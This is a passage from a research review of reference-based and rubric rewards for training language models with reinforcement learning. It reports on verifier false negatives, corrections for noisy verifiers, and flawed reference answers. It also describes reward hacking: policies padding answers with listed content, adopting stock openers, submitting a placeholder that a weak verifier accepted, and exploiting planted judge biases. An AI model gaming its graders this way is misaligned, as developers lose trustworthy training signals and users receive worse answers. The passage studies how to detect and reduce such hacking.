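Summarization had shown the same problem in 2017. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a model to summarise news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. Compared with ordinary training on the references, this raised ROUGE-L from 35.5 to 39.1 but lowered human readers' average rating of readability from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. A third model, trained on a mixture of the reward and the ordinary objective, had a ROUGE-L of only 36.9 but the highest readability, 7.04. Yan, Wang and colleagues later used the same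 remedy, mixing the two objectives, for BLEURT.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE scores matched people's preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained without reinforcement learning. On summaries from the better policies trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

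When they trained policies to push their reward model's score very high, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the score and human preference moved in opposite directions. Over-optimization is therefore not limited to reference-based rewards. A reference-based reward has the advantage of comparing each output with text written by a human or a stronger model, while a reward model has no such text to keep it from drifting. But BLEURT scored the hotel reviews highly even though it compared each one with a reference.

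The 2026 Tibetan study is a more recent example of ROUGE-L and a judge ranking summaries differently. The summaries were headlines, and the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred those from the model with the lower ROUGE-L score.

### What evidence would settle the question

Most of these results leave room for doubt because the researchers had too few people rate the outputs, or none. A decisive test would train a current language model on one reference-based reward and save copies at regular intervals. People would then rate translations from all of the copies, including those saved long after a developer would normally stop training. Most of the studies compare only the starting model with the best-scoring copy, which can miss an improvement that appeared and then disappeared in between.

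The raters would need to read both languages and see the source text but not the reference. A rater who sees the reference may penalise a correct translation for differing from it, as the metric does. The raters would also need to judge whole documents. Google's raters scored isolated sentences, where a current model is unlikely to make many errors that an ordinary rater would notice. Professional translators who mark each error and its severity would detect smaller differences than an overall rating does.

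The sample would have to be much larger than in past studies. If people prefer the trained policy in 55% of the cases where they have a preference, detecting this with 80% probability at the usual significance level takes about 780 such cases. About half of the sentences in Shu and colleagues' comparison of adequacy were ties, so a similar study would need around 1,700 sentences, compared with their 150.

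Automatic metrics would still be useful as a check if they came from a different family than the reward metric and played no part in the reward. Developers can also run two tests during training that need little compute. The first counts how often the policy gives the same output for different inputs, which would have exposed the hotel review immediately. The second scores each output against the reference for a different input. Li and colleagues could have run this test on PrefBERT, and it would also have exposed the hotel review.

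If human ratings rose with the score across copies, the sceptics would be wrong about that reward, at least up to the amount of training tested. If the ratings levelled off or fell while the score kept rising, the point where this began would show developers how far they could safely train. That point would probably differ between rewards and languages, as it did for BLEURT, so a result for one wouldn't be enough to judge the others.

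## Correct answers marked wrong for differing from the reference

The hotel reviews that BLEURT scored so highly were false positives, and anyone who read the output could spot them. False negatives are harder to notice, because a policy trained against one reference may stop giving some of its correct answers while its remaining output looks normal.

### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a policy generates eight answers to a question. Two are correct and close to the reference, two are correct but take a different approach, and four are wrong. A strict verifier gives 1 to the two close answers and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so under GRPO the two close answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update therefore penalizes the correct but different answers as much as the wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, all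 four correct answers would get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

In a simplified model, each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its advantage. Correct answers that differ from the reference and wrong answers then shrink together, staying in a ratio of one to two. By the time the matching answers have grown from 25% of the policy's output to 90%, the different correct answers have fallen from 25% to 3.3% and the wrong ones from 50% to 6.7%. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 93%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the loss of different correct answers.

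The verifier would also appear to have improved. It rejects half of the correct answers at the start and about 4% at the end, although it applies the same standard throughout. An audit late in training would find few false negatives because the policy has mostly stopped producing the correct answers that the verifier rejects.

In a real policy, different answers draw on the same knowledge, so training on one can make another more probable, as Zhou and colleagues suggested for equivalent ways of writing a number. False negatives also only waste a question when none of the eight answers matches the reference, which happens in about 10% of groups if each answer has a 25% chance of matching. The damage comes from groups in which some correct answers match and others don't.

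### Random errors and errors tied to form

Whether false negatives distort training depends on which correct answers they hit. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a source of noise. Let R be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false-negative rate. Then

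expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × R

A wrong answer earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. In the main simulations, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, so the averages are 0.1 and 0.8. Correct answers still earn more on average as long as a and b add up to less than 1, but the errors shrink the gap between right and wrong answers and make each update noisier.

This assumes that a and b are the same for every answer, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue of real verifiers. In the group of eight, the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, so the formula with a at 0 and b at 0.5 gives every correct answer an expected reward of 0.5. But the correct answers that match the reference always earn 1, and those that differ from it always earn 0, the same as the wrong answers. If the verifier also accepts some wrong answers because they resemble the reference, it can score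 a wrong answer above a correct one, as it did with the two answers about leaves.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with

(observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. These rewards average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The forward correction needs only b. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by b and that of a rejected answer by b − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. These weights average zero for correct answers and −(1 − a − b) for wrong ones. On average the update lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones.

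Neither correction would change anything in standard GRPO, because both only shift and rescale the reward. Cai and colleagues show this, so they don't divide by the group's standard deviation, which makes their results harder to interpret. By default, their backward correction also subtracts the average for the other answers in the group. This cancels a and leaves the uncorrected reward on a larger scale. Any gain must come from the new scaling, and a run with uncorrected rewards and the same scaling would test this. The forward correction is a bigger change because it subtracts no group average, so it lowers the probability of all eight answers when the verifier rejects all eight.

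The main experiments used small models and six sets of mathematics problems. With a rule-based checker as the verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 20.3% to 31.6%. Cai and colleagues then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Rewarding the answers that the small model accepted gave 30.1%, and did worse than the rule-based checker alone for three of the four models they trained, possibly because the small model also accepted wrong answers. Using the rechecks only to estimate b for the forward correction gave 33.7%, and beat the rule-based checker alone on all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

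In another experiment, the simulated verifier's errors depended on the answer's format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in a risky one, such as a decimal or an answer without the usual box around it. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without a correction left the model at 17.6%, below its starting point of 20.3%, while the backward correction reached 31.2% and the forward one 31.9%. The drop is surprising because even in the risky formats the verifier accepted 55% of correct answers, far more than the 20% of wrong ones. The corrections can't have worked by identifying the correct answers that the verifier had rejected, because neither takes the format into account. The change in scaling may again explain much of the recovery.

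Cai and colleagues also derive the bias that remains when a verifier's errors depend on more than correctness. It is the covariance, among equally correct answers, between the verdicts and the features that an update would strengthen. For random errors it is zero. If a verifier is more likely to accept the reference's phrasing, every update includes a push towards that phrasing. In the group of eight, with b at 0.5, the forward correction gives the matching answers +0.5 and the other six −0.5. Correct answers that differ from the reference are still penalized as much as wrong ones, and no correction based on the verdict alone could separate them.

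### How often graders reject correct answers

For mathematics, Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule had marked wrong were correct. Language models that compare an answer with references reject fewer correct answers, but most of their errors are still correct answers marked wrong.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied short factual questions. On 624 answers with human labels, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts based on the references rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of these wrong rejections came from incomplete references. In a later example, the question is where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The references name only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the judge gave the answer "Melbourne" zero.

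They also picked out 26 answers that an existing dataset marks as wrong but their own annotators judged correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

A second test used 998 new answers from five question-answering systems. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them without seeing the references, and marked 384 as correct or incorrect. The table shows each grader's average scores for correct and wrong answers, weighted to represent the full set. The last column is the gap between these two averages, which corresponds to 1 − a − b in the noise model.

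| Grader | Score lost by correct answers | Score given to wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Overlap score (F1 on words) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| BEM, a learned metric | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Yes-or-no judge with references | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Judge with references and retrieved facts | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.85 |

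Every grader except BEM withheld more credit from correct answers than it gave to wrong ones. BEM rejected fewer correct answers than the yes-or-no judge, but it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.40, which would be a serious weakness in a training reward.

Four earlier graders sometimes declined to judge an answer. Depending on the grader, 79% to 89% of those answers were correct, although each grader declined only 9 to 28 times. Su and colleagues instruct their verifier to reply NO when an answer is unclear, so many of the answers it rejects for that reason may be correct.

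Feng and colleagues also show that optimising against such labels can make results worse. They compared rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. On 141 answers, the rules that looked best under exact-match labels did worse than the unadjusted confidence under human labels. If a system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, these rules would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions the effect was much smaller and could have been chance.

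The same happens with paragraph-length answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about Korean fire-safety regulations, with official replies from the National Fire Agency as references. GPT-4o answered the questions and graded the answers against the references, and two of the paper's authors checked its grades. Of all the answers, GPT-4o rejected 10.8% that the people accepted and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. The people accepted 72% of the answers, so GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct ones and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones.

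Some of the rejected answers agreed with the official reply but were less specific. The judge's instructions required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the reference, so in some of these cases the judge may have applied a stricter standard than the people did. Either way, training would lower the probability of correct answers that are less detailed than the reference.

Overlap scores did much worse on these questions. When models received the relevant regulations, the judge accepted 59% of GPT-4o's answers, the highest share among five models, but GPT-4o had the second-lowest ROUGE-L, at 26.5. Qwen3-8B had the highest ROUGE-L, at 39.0, but the judge accepted only 18% of its answers. The judge was GPT-4o, which may favour its own answers, but the people who checked its grades were more generous to those answers than it was.

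Neither study trained a policy on these graders, so the rates describe a grader at the start of training. The 3% rate could grow quickly once a policy learned to exploit the grader.

### Several references, retrieved facts and partial credit

Adding references helps, but coverage grows slowly. In the group of eight, if a second reference takes the same approach as the two correct answers that differed from the first, all four correct answers earn 1 and get an advantage of +1. If correct answers come in four equally common forms and references are picked at random, one reference covers 25% of correct answers, three cover 58% on average and five cover 76%. An essay question has far more than four good answers, so each reference would cover a smaller share.

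References from a single model probably vary less than randomly chosen ones, which may be why adding more barely helped RLVRR. Extra references also didn't help Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained policy. But benchmark averages can't show whether the extra references protected unusual correct answers.

Retrieved facts let a grader accept a correct answer that no reference contains. FactForm, the grader in the last row of the table, accepts an answer if it matches a reference and consults other evidence only if it doesn't. A language model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. The judge then fills in a form with fixed options, and a program converts the form into a score. A policy couldn't influence the search, because the search doesn't use the policy's answer, and the same note could be used to grade every answer to the question. At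 the study's prices, grading eight answers once each would cost about one cent per question, roughly three times as much as with a judge that has only the references.

FactForm reduced the score that correct answers lost from 0.20 to 0.08, but it gave wrong answers more than twice as much score as the yes-or-no judge did. For example, the reference answer for a gale's number on the Beaufort wind scale is 8, but an answer of 9 scored 0.98 because the note loosely described gales as covering forces 8 and 9. FactForm was also less accurate than the yes-or-no judge on answers that the dataset marks as correct, where the references already suffice.

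Most of the improvement didn't depend on retrieval. Without the note, the judge relied on its own knowledge when an answer didn't match, and correct answers lost 0.115 on average, much closer to FactForm's 0.082 than to the yes-or-no judge's 0.198. But a judge that overrules the reference from its own knowledge is partly a reward model, and Feng and colleagues cite evidence that judges without a reference are too generous to wrong answers. For an essay with an unusual structure, no search result would show whether the judge should accept it.

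If the two correct answers that differ from the reference earn partial credit of 0.5 instead of 0, the advantages in the group of eight become +1.51 for the matching answers, +0.30 for the different ones and −0.90 for the wrong ones. Any credit above one third puts the different answers above the group's mean. This threshold rises as the policy improves. When four answers match, two are different and two are wrong, the different answers need more than two thirds to gain probability. A fixed amount of partial credit may therefore make the different answers more likely early in training but less likely later.

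Partial credit must also go to the right answers, but a wrong answer that shares phrases with the reference can earn it too, as the false answer about leaves did. RLVRR gives credit for each key point, which doesn't help a correct answer that uses none of the keywords. FactForm instead bases partial credit on how the answer relates to the reference. When the note doesn't settle the matter, an answer that is less precise than the reference gets 0.85 and one that covers only some of the items asked for gets 0.6, before a small adjustment for the judge's overall confidence.

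### Whether answers become more alike

If training punishes correct answers that differ from the reference, a policy's answers should become more alike. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* tests this with Self-BLEU, which is higher when several answers to the same question share more word sequences. With five answers per question, the policy trained with RLVRR scored 24.0, compared with 23.9 for the policy trained with a reward model and 23.7 for the developer's own tuned version. The paper concludes that its method doesn't reduce diversity.

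The figures suggest that RLVRR reduces variety no more than a reward model does. But they compare finished models, and all three may have lost variety during training. Self-BLEU also measures wording, so it would count five answers that make the same argument in different words as varied. And RLVRR is a mild case because its content score counts only keywords. A verifier that requires an exact match could narrow a policy's answers much more.

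A fall in variety wouldn't by itself prove that the reference caused it, since even a constant reward concentrated the choices of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation model.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing only the reference. It would need questions with several known kinds of correct answer, such as math problems that can be solved in different ways or public policy questions with different defensible recommendations. Before training, researchers would sample perhaps 64 answers per question, and people who hadn't seen the reference would mark the correct ones and sort them by approach. Two copies of the policy would then train on the same questions with the same reward, but with references that take different approaches. A third copy would get a reward of 1 for any correct answer, whatever its approach, to measure how much variety reinforcement learning removes regardless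 of the reference.

The researchers would repeat the sampling at intervals and count how many approaches remain among the correct answers. In the simplified model, the correct but different answers fall from 16 of 64 samples to about 2, a drop that would be easy to detect over a few hundred questions. If each policy kept the approach of its own reference and lost the others, while the third copy kept several, the reference would be the cause. If all three lost the same approaches, reinforcement learning itself would be the cause, and adding references wouldn't bring them back.

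## Answers that copy the surface of the reference

Besides losing some correct answers that differ from the reference, a policy may copy the reference's length, headings and stock phrases. It may list more and more content so that some of it matches the reference. It may also find answers that the verifier accepts for no good reason, as BLEURT accepted the hotel reviews.

### Openers, headings and length

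After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its benchmark answers with "Certainly!", and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% that way. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's pretraining. They argue that the models didn't pick the phrase up from the references, because it occurs in fewer than 1% of the references in the main training runs.

Two of their other results support this. When a reward model supplied the reward without a reference, the same two models began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!". Llama-3.1-8B rarely used either phrase, although its references came from the same pool.

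The paper doesn't explain the amplification, but a likely cause is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Before training, the Qwen models sometimes ignored the request. An answer that opens with "Certainly!" probably goes on to address the request, so it shares more words with the reference than other answers to the same prompt do. Training on that answer makes the opener more probable along with the useful text after it.

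Chang and colleagues also measured the length and layout of the benchmark answers. Repetition is how often runs of one to four words recur within an answer. The last column shows the share of answers with any Markdown formatting, such as headings or bold type.

| Policy | Training | Tokens per answer | Repetition | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning on references | 947 | 20.1% | 48.3% |
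| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model | 554 | 13.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BLEU | 686 | 15.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fine-tuning on references | 1,260 | 22.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reward model | 701 | 15.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BLEU | 922 | 19.5% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on references | 675 | 17.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 764 | 16.0% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLEU | 578 | 18.9% | 62.1% |

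The fine-tuned models' use of Markdown is a rough guide to how often the references use it. The BLEU-trained policies used it 13 to 23 points more often than the fine-tuned models, whereas the rates should have been close if BLEU had mainly taught the references' layout. The BLEU-trained policies don't seem to have learned the references' length either. Chang and colleagues kept only references of up to 512 tokens, but the policies' average benchmark answer was longer. The paper doesn't report Markdown use or average length for the untrained models or the references, so we can't tell how far each kind of training moved the policy, or in which direction.

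RLVRR deliberately rewards the policy for matching the reference's length and layout, so copying them would be a sign that training had worked. Readers would have to judge whether the answers had improved.

### Listing more content

When a reward gives credit for each point an answer contains, a policy gains by mentioning everything that might earn credit. In the Scale AI paper *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML, 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the harm this does. The team includes Gunjal, who had led the company's earlier work in favour of rubric rewards.

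They trained the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had a list of weighted criteria, taken from a collection whose developers derive the criteria from reference responses. The judge that supplied the rewards was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in some runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the trained policies but supplied no rewards.

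On the medical questions, even the policy trained with the stronger judge did badly. A panel of three models preferred its answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts when given the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% without them. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Answers became 2.8 times as long.

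The criteria explain much of this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for containing something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a list can include the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it can mislead.

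The judges without criteria may have exaggerated the decline. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which nearly describes the trained policy's fault. On their scale, a fall of 0.85 in factual correctness means roughly one more false claim per answer. An answer almost three times as long could contain one more false claim and still have a lower error rate. No human readers compared the answers, and some patients might prefer the fuller one.

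However, the study casts doubt on HealthBench as a measure of progress. The policy trained with the stronger judge improved on HealthBench, while judges without criteria came to prefer the untrained model. In HealthBench's own criteria, 76.1% of the weight goes to whether an answer contains something, so the benchmark can reward the same listing. The 4.2-point gain on HealthBench that Gunjal and colleagues reported for criteria based on references may partly reflect longer lists.

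Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found that answers grew longer. They used a weighted average of criteria to train a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended science questions. After 100 steps, its answers averaged more than 8,192 tokens. A policy trained on questions with rule-checkable answers wrote about 6,300 tokens per answer and improved more.

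To fix this, Chen and colleagues added a check of the final answer, with a weight of 4, to criteria weighted between 0.3 and 1. This raised accuracy on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond to 50.8%, compared with 48.7% for the plain average and 47.5% before training. An average question has 14.5 criteria, 4.3 of them essential, so the final answer accounts for between 23% and 35% of the maximum reward. A policy could still earn most of the reward with a wrong conclusion, although Chen and colleagues call the check dominant.

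### Taking credit away for errors

Listing many claims raises the reward because a wrong claim usually gets the same score as an omitted one. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes wrong claims in answers to medical questions. Its judge marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average of these marks. The judge also marks two general criteria, factual correctness and appropriateness, on every question.

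Suppose a policy can add a sentence about one of K criteria, and the sentence will be right with probability p and wrong otherwise. With ordinary criteria, it gains p/K on average, so it should always add the sentence. With negative credit, it gains

p × (1/K) − (1 − p) × (1/K) = (2p − 1)/K

so guessing pays only if p is above one half. This discourages wild guesses but not moderately risky ones. An answer with two correct points and one error scores 1/3, the same as an answer with one correct point and nothing else. In medicine, the error might do far more harm than the extra correct point does good.

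Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 prompts with ordinary scoring and with negative credit, keeping all other settings the same, including a penalty for very long answers. Negative credit raised the average over six medical benchmarks from 49.26 to 51.51, and the score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 32.71 to 36.40. The complete method, which also compares answers in pairs when a whole group has the same reward, averaged 51.76 and produced the shortest answers of all the variants. They describe the pattern as "consistent with reward hacking" under ordinary scoring, since longer answers could earn more credit.

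They also cite the training reward, which was about 0.80 with ordinary scoring and 0.75 with negative credit. This comparison means little because negative credit would lower the average even for identical answers, as long as the judge marked the same points as correct.

The medical gain is also weaker evidence than it seems, because half of it comes from PubMedQA, a test on medical research abstracts. Negative credit raised the PubMedQA score from 64.8 to 71.6, but the untrained model scored 76.4, so negative credit only recovered part of what training had lost.

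Each variant was trained only once, and another result in the paper suggests that runs can differ a lot. The pairwise comparisons changed the update for only 90 of about 15,500 groups, which seems unlikely to explain why the IFEval score rose from 44.4 to 74.7. If chance can move IFEval this much, it could also explain the 2.25-point gain on the medical average. The argument for negative credit is sound, but one small experiment can't establish how well negative credit works.

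### Answers accepted for no good reason

Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on 100,000 open-ended questions with a yes-or-no reward from a verifier, Qwen3-4B, which compared the policy's final answer with the reference. Rewards were high, but accuracy on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond fell from 47.5% to 42.7%. On an open-ended version of the test, it fell from 16.3% to 9.8%, although the paper elsewhere gives 24.6% for what seems to be the same starting model. The multiple-choice result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a verifier.

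The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.124 for the rewards of 1,000 answers. When every reward is 0 or 1 and most are 1, this implies that the verifier accepted about 98% of the answers, even though its instructions were to be strict and to answer "No" when in doubt.

In an early version of the experiment, the policy stopped answering questions. The prompt specified a format for the final answer at the end of each response, with the word ANSWER as a placeholder. The policy began to submit the placeholder itself, and the verifier accepted it. On a question about how animals perceive the world, for example, the verifier attributed the text of the reference to the policy and judged that it contained every key point. Within one pass over the data, the policy was submitting nothing else. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to reject placeholders, which stopped this trick but didn't make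 the verdicts reliable.

Chen and colleagues give two examples of the errors that remained. One question asked for the medical definition of a leiomyoma. The policy correctly answered "a benign neoplasm composed of smooth muscle cells", but the verifier rejected this because the reference also mentions where these tumours occur and that they grow slowly. Another question asked what a low haemoglobin level might indicate. The reference lists anaemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and haemolysis, and the policy named iron deficiency anaemia, a lack of vitamin B12 or folate, and bone marrow disorders. The verifier accepted this, but they count it as wrong because it covers only one of the four conditions.

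The second example is weaker than they suggest. All the conditions in the policy's answer are real causes of low haemoglobin, so a doctor might well accept it. The two examples show more clearly that the verifier is inconsistent. It rejected one answer for leaving out secondary details and accepted another that left out most of the reference's main points.

The verifier in this experiment was a small general model with no special training for the task, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that Su and colleagues and Ma and colleagues achieved with trained verifiers and short answers. But Zhao and colleagues found that even strong commercial models with access to the reference sometimes reward answers with no substance.

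Grading against criteria doesn't remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and all three panel members rejected it. In 36.0% of them, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited content that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic.

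### How far better judges help

Better judges reduce this kind of error considerably. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that a policy had newly satisfied, according to its training judge, since the previous check 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the start and 65% at the end. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b stayed near its best score to the end. Even when policies of up to 32 billion parameters were trained with the weaker judge, the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 percentage points.

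The stronger judge's remaining errors may be overstated. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using an accuracy score that counts passes and failures equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and gpt-oss-120b scored about 80. It therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

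But a better judge doesn't fix a flawed list of criteria. In the ratings without criteria, overall quality on medical questions fell 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell 1.65 and 0.31. The judges still rated the untrained model higher, even though gpt-oss-120b had applied the criteria much more accurately. The stronger judge also costs much more to run, which is one reason developers use weak ones.

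*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer when the bias had less to do with the task. In another study, policies exploited judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever the judge's size. When the judges did reason, the policy's answers also fooled the stronger model used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on creative writing. A better judge can therefore make exploitation harder to detect.

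### Separating substance from surface

If a policy learned a habit from the references, training should have brought it closer to them in that respect. Developers can test this by measuring the same feature, such as the share of answers with headings, in the references and in the policy's answers before and after training. They can also train a second policy with a reward that uses no reference. Chang and colleagues did part of this for "Certainly!", which makes their explanation persuasive, but they did not do it for Markdown or length. Developers could also remove openers and formatting from the answers of the trained and untrained policies before readers compare them. If the trained policy's advantage disappears, it came from presentation.

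Developers need to count claims to detect listing. A policy that lists more will make more supported and unsupported claims, so the share that are supported is more informative than the total. Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained policy scored higher than the one trained with a reward model on two of three sets of questions, and the same on the third, under VeriScore, which combines that share with the number of supported claims. This is only weak evidence against listing, since making more supported claims can also raise the score. Judges without criteria can also detect listing, but they should get neutral instructions about length.

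A second judge helps detect undeserved credit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy every 20 steps, on questions unlike those in training. A growing gap between their scores is the sign of exploitation. A fixed gap doesn't count, since one judge may just be more lenient. This check misses listing, because both judges use the same criteria. Multiple-choice tests need no judge, and one exposed the failure of Chen and colleagues' verifier, but they measure little of how well a policy writes.

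Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They put the criteria into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the criteria:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the criteria − log-probability per token with them)

The gap is normally negative. The closer it gets to zero, the more the policy writes as it would if it could read the criteria. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's reward was highest at or near the end. Developers can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training with a weak judge. But this works only if the criteria describe a good answer. With the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking while judges that weren't shown the criteria came to prefer the untrained model.

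## Wrong and incomplete references

Even when a reward accurately measures how well answers match the reference, it can train the policy to give bad answers if the reference is flawed. A reference may contain a false statement, omit something important, be out of date, or give one expert's opinion on a matter where experts differ.

### What each defect teaches

Suppose the reference about leaves wrongly says "Leaves look green because chlorophyll absorbs green light". A model verifier that follows it gives 1 to an answer that repeats the mistake and 0 to one that says chlorophyll reflects green light. An overlap score does less damage here because one wrong word hardly changes it. ROUGE-L gives these answers 1 and 0.875, and if two other answers in the group score 0.2 each, the correct answer still gets an advantage of +0.82, against +1.16 for the false one. With a likelihood reward, the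 damage depends on the reference's length. A short wrong reference favours reasoning that leads to the wrong conclusion, while one false word in a long reference barely affects the average over its tokens.

A reference can also omit useful advice. Suppose a 100-word reference about a sprained ankle leaves out when to see a doctor. A 100-word answer that shares 50 words with it in order has a ROUGE-L of 0.5. Adding 20 words of this advice lowers the score to 0.45, so the policy learns to leave the advice out. A model verifier may ignore the addition, which gives the policy no reason to include it. VeriFree and RLPR never score the policy's own answer, and reasoning about when to see a doctor does little to make this reference more probable.

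An outdated reference answer has the same effect as a factually wrong one, but the policy is more likely to give the outdated answer unprompted because it has learned from old texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that such errors remain in texts on EU law and Internet standards, along with retracted research, although a single AI model made all of the study's judgements. A verifier that learned from texts of the same period may share the outdated belief.

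If experts disagree and the reference was written by one of them, a verifier gives 0 to an answer that agrees with another expert. Over many questions, the policy learns to present one side as settled. An overlap score also pushes the policy towards that expert's vocabulary, and a likelihood reward favours reasoning that argues for the expert's view over reasoning that weighs both sides.

### How many references are wrong

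Audits of reference answers report error rates from under 2% to 62%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how people produced the references and what the auditors counted as errors.

MedCalc-Bench is a set of patient notes with questions about medical scores. To produce its labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and scripts computed the score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels are wrong or can't be computed from the note. They rechecked each label by running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search five times, and accepted a result only if at least four runs agreed.

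Physicians then recomputed 50 scores from the cases where the old and new labels differed most. Their answers matched the new labels in 74% of these cases and the old labels in 20%. The new labels were clearly better, but these aren't error rates for the whole test, since the cases were picked for disagreement. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, also found over 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, so a label may be wrong even where GPT-4 read the note correctly.

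BIRD, a collection of questions paired with SQL database queries, may be worse. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 random training questions, with one author proposing corrections and another verifying them. They changed 372, or 62%. *SALUS* (2026) reports that a manual review of 200 random questions from BIRD's development set found 68 errors, or 34%. BIRD's maintainers left 47 of those 68 unchanged in their November 2025 update. The two samples come from different parts of BIRD, and the reviewers may also have applied different standards.

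Error rates are much lower where people wrote the answers and others checked them. In *ListQA* (2026), a set of factual questions with answers from Wikipedia tables, an audit of 481 questions found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that a hand check of 100 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA found 3 wrong references and 5 incomplete ones. Annotation by a model can also be accurate. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that one of 50 training problems in a legal dataset was unanswerable and that the model's annotation errors were minor.

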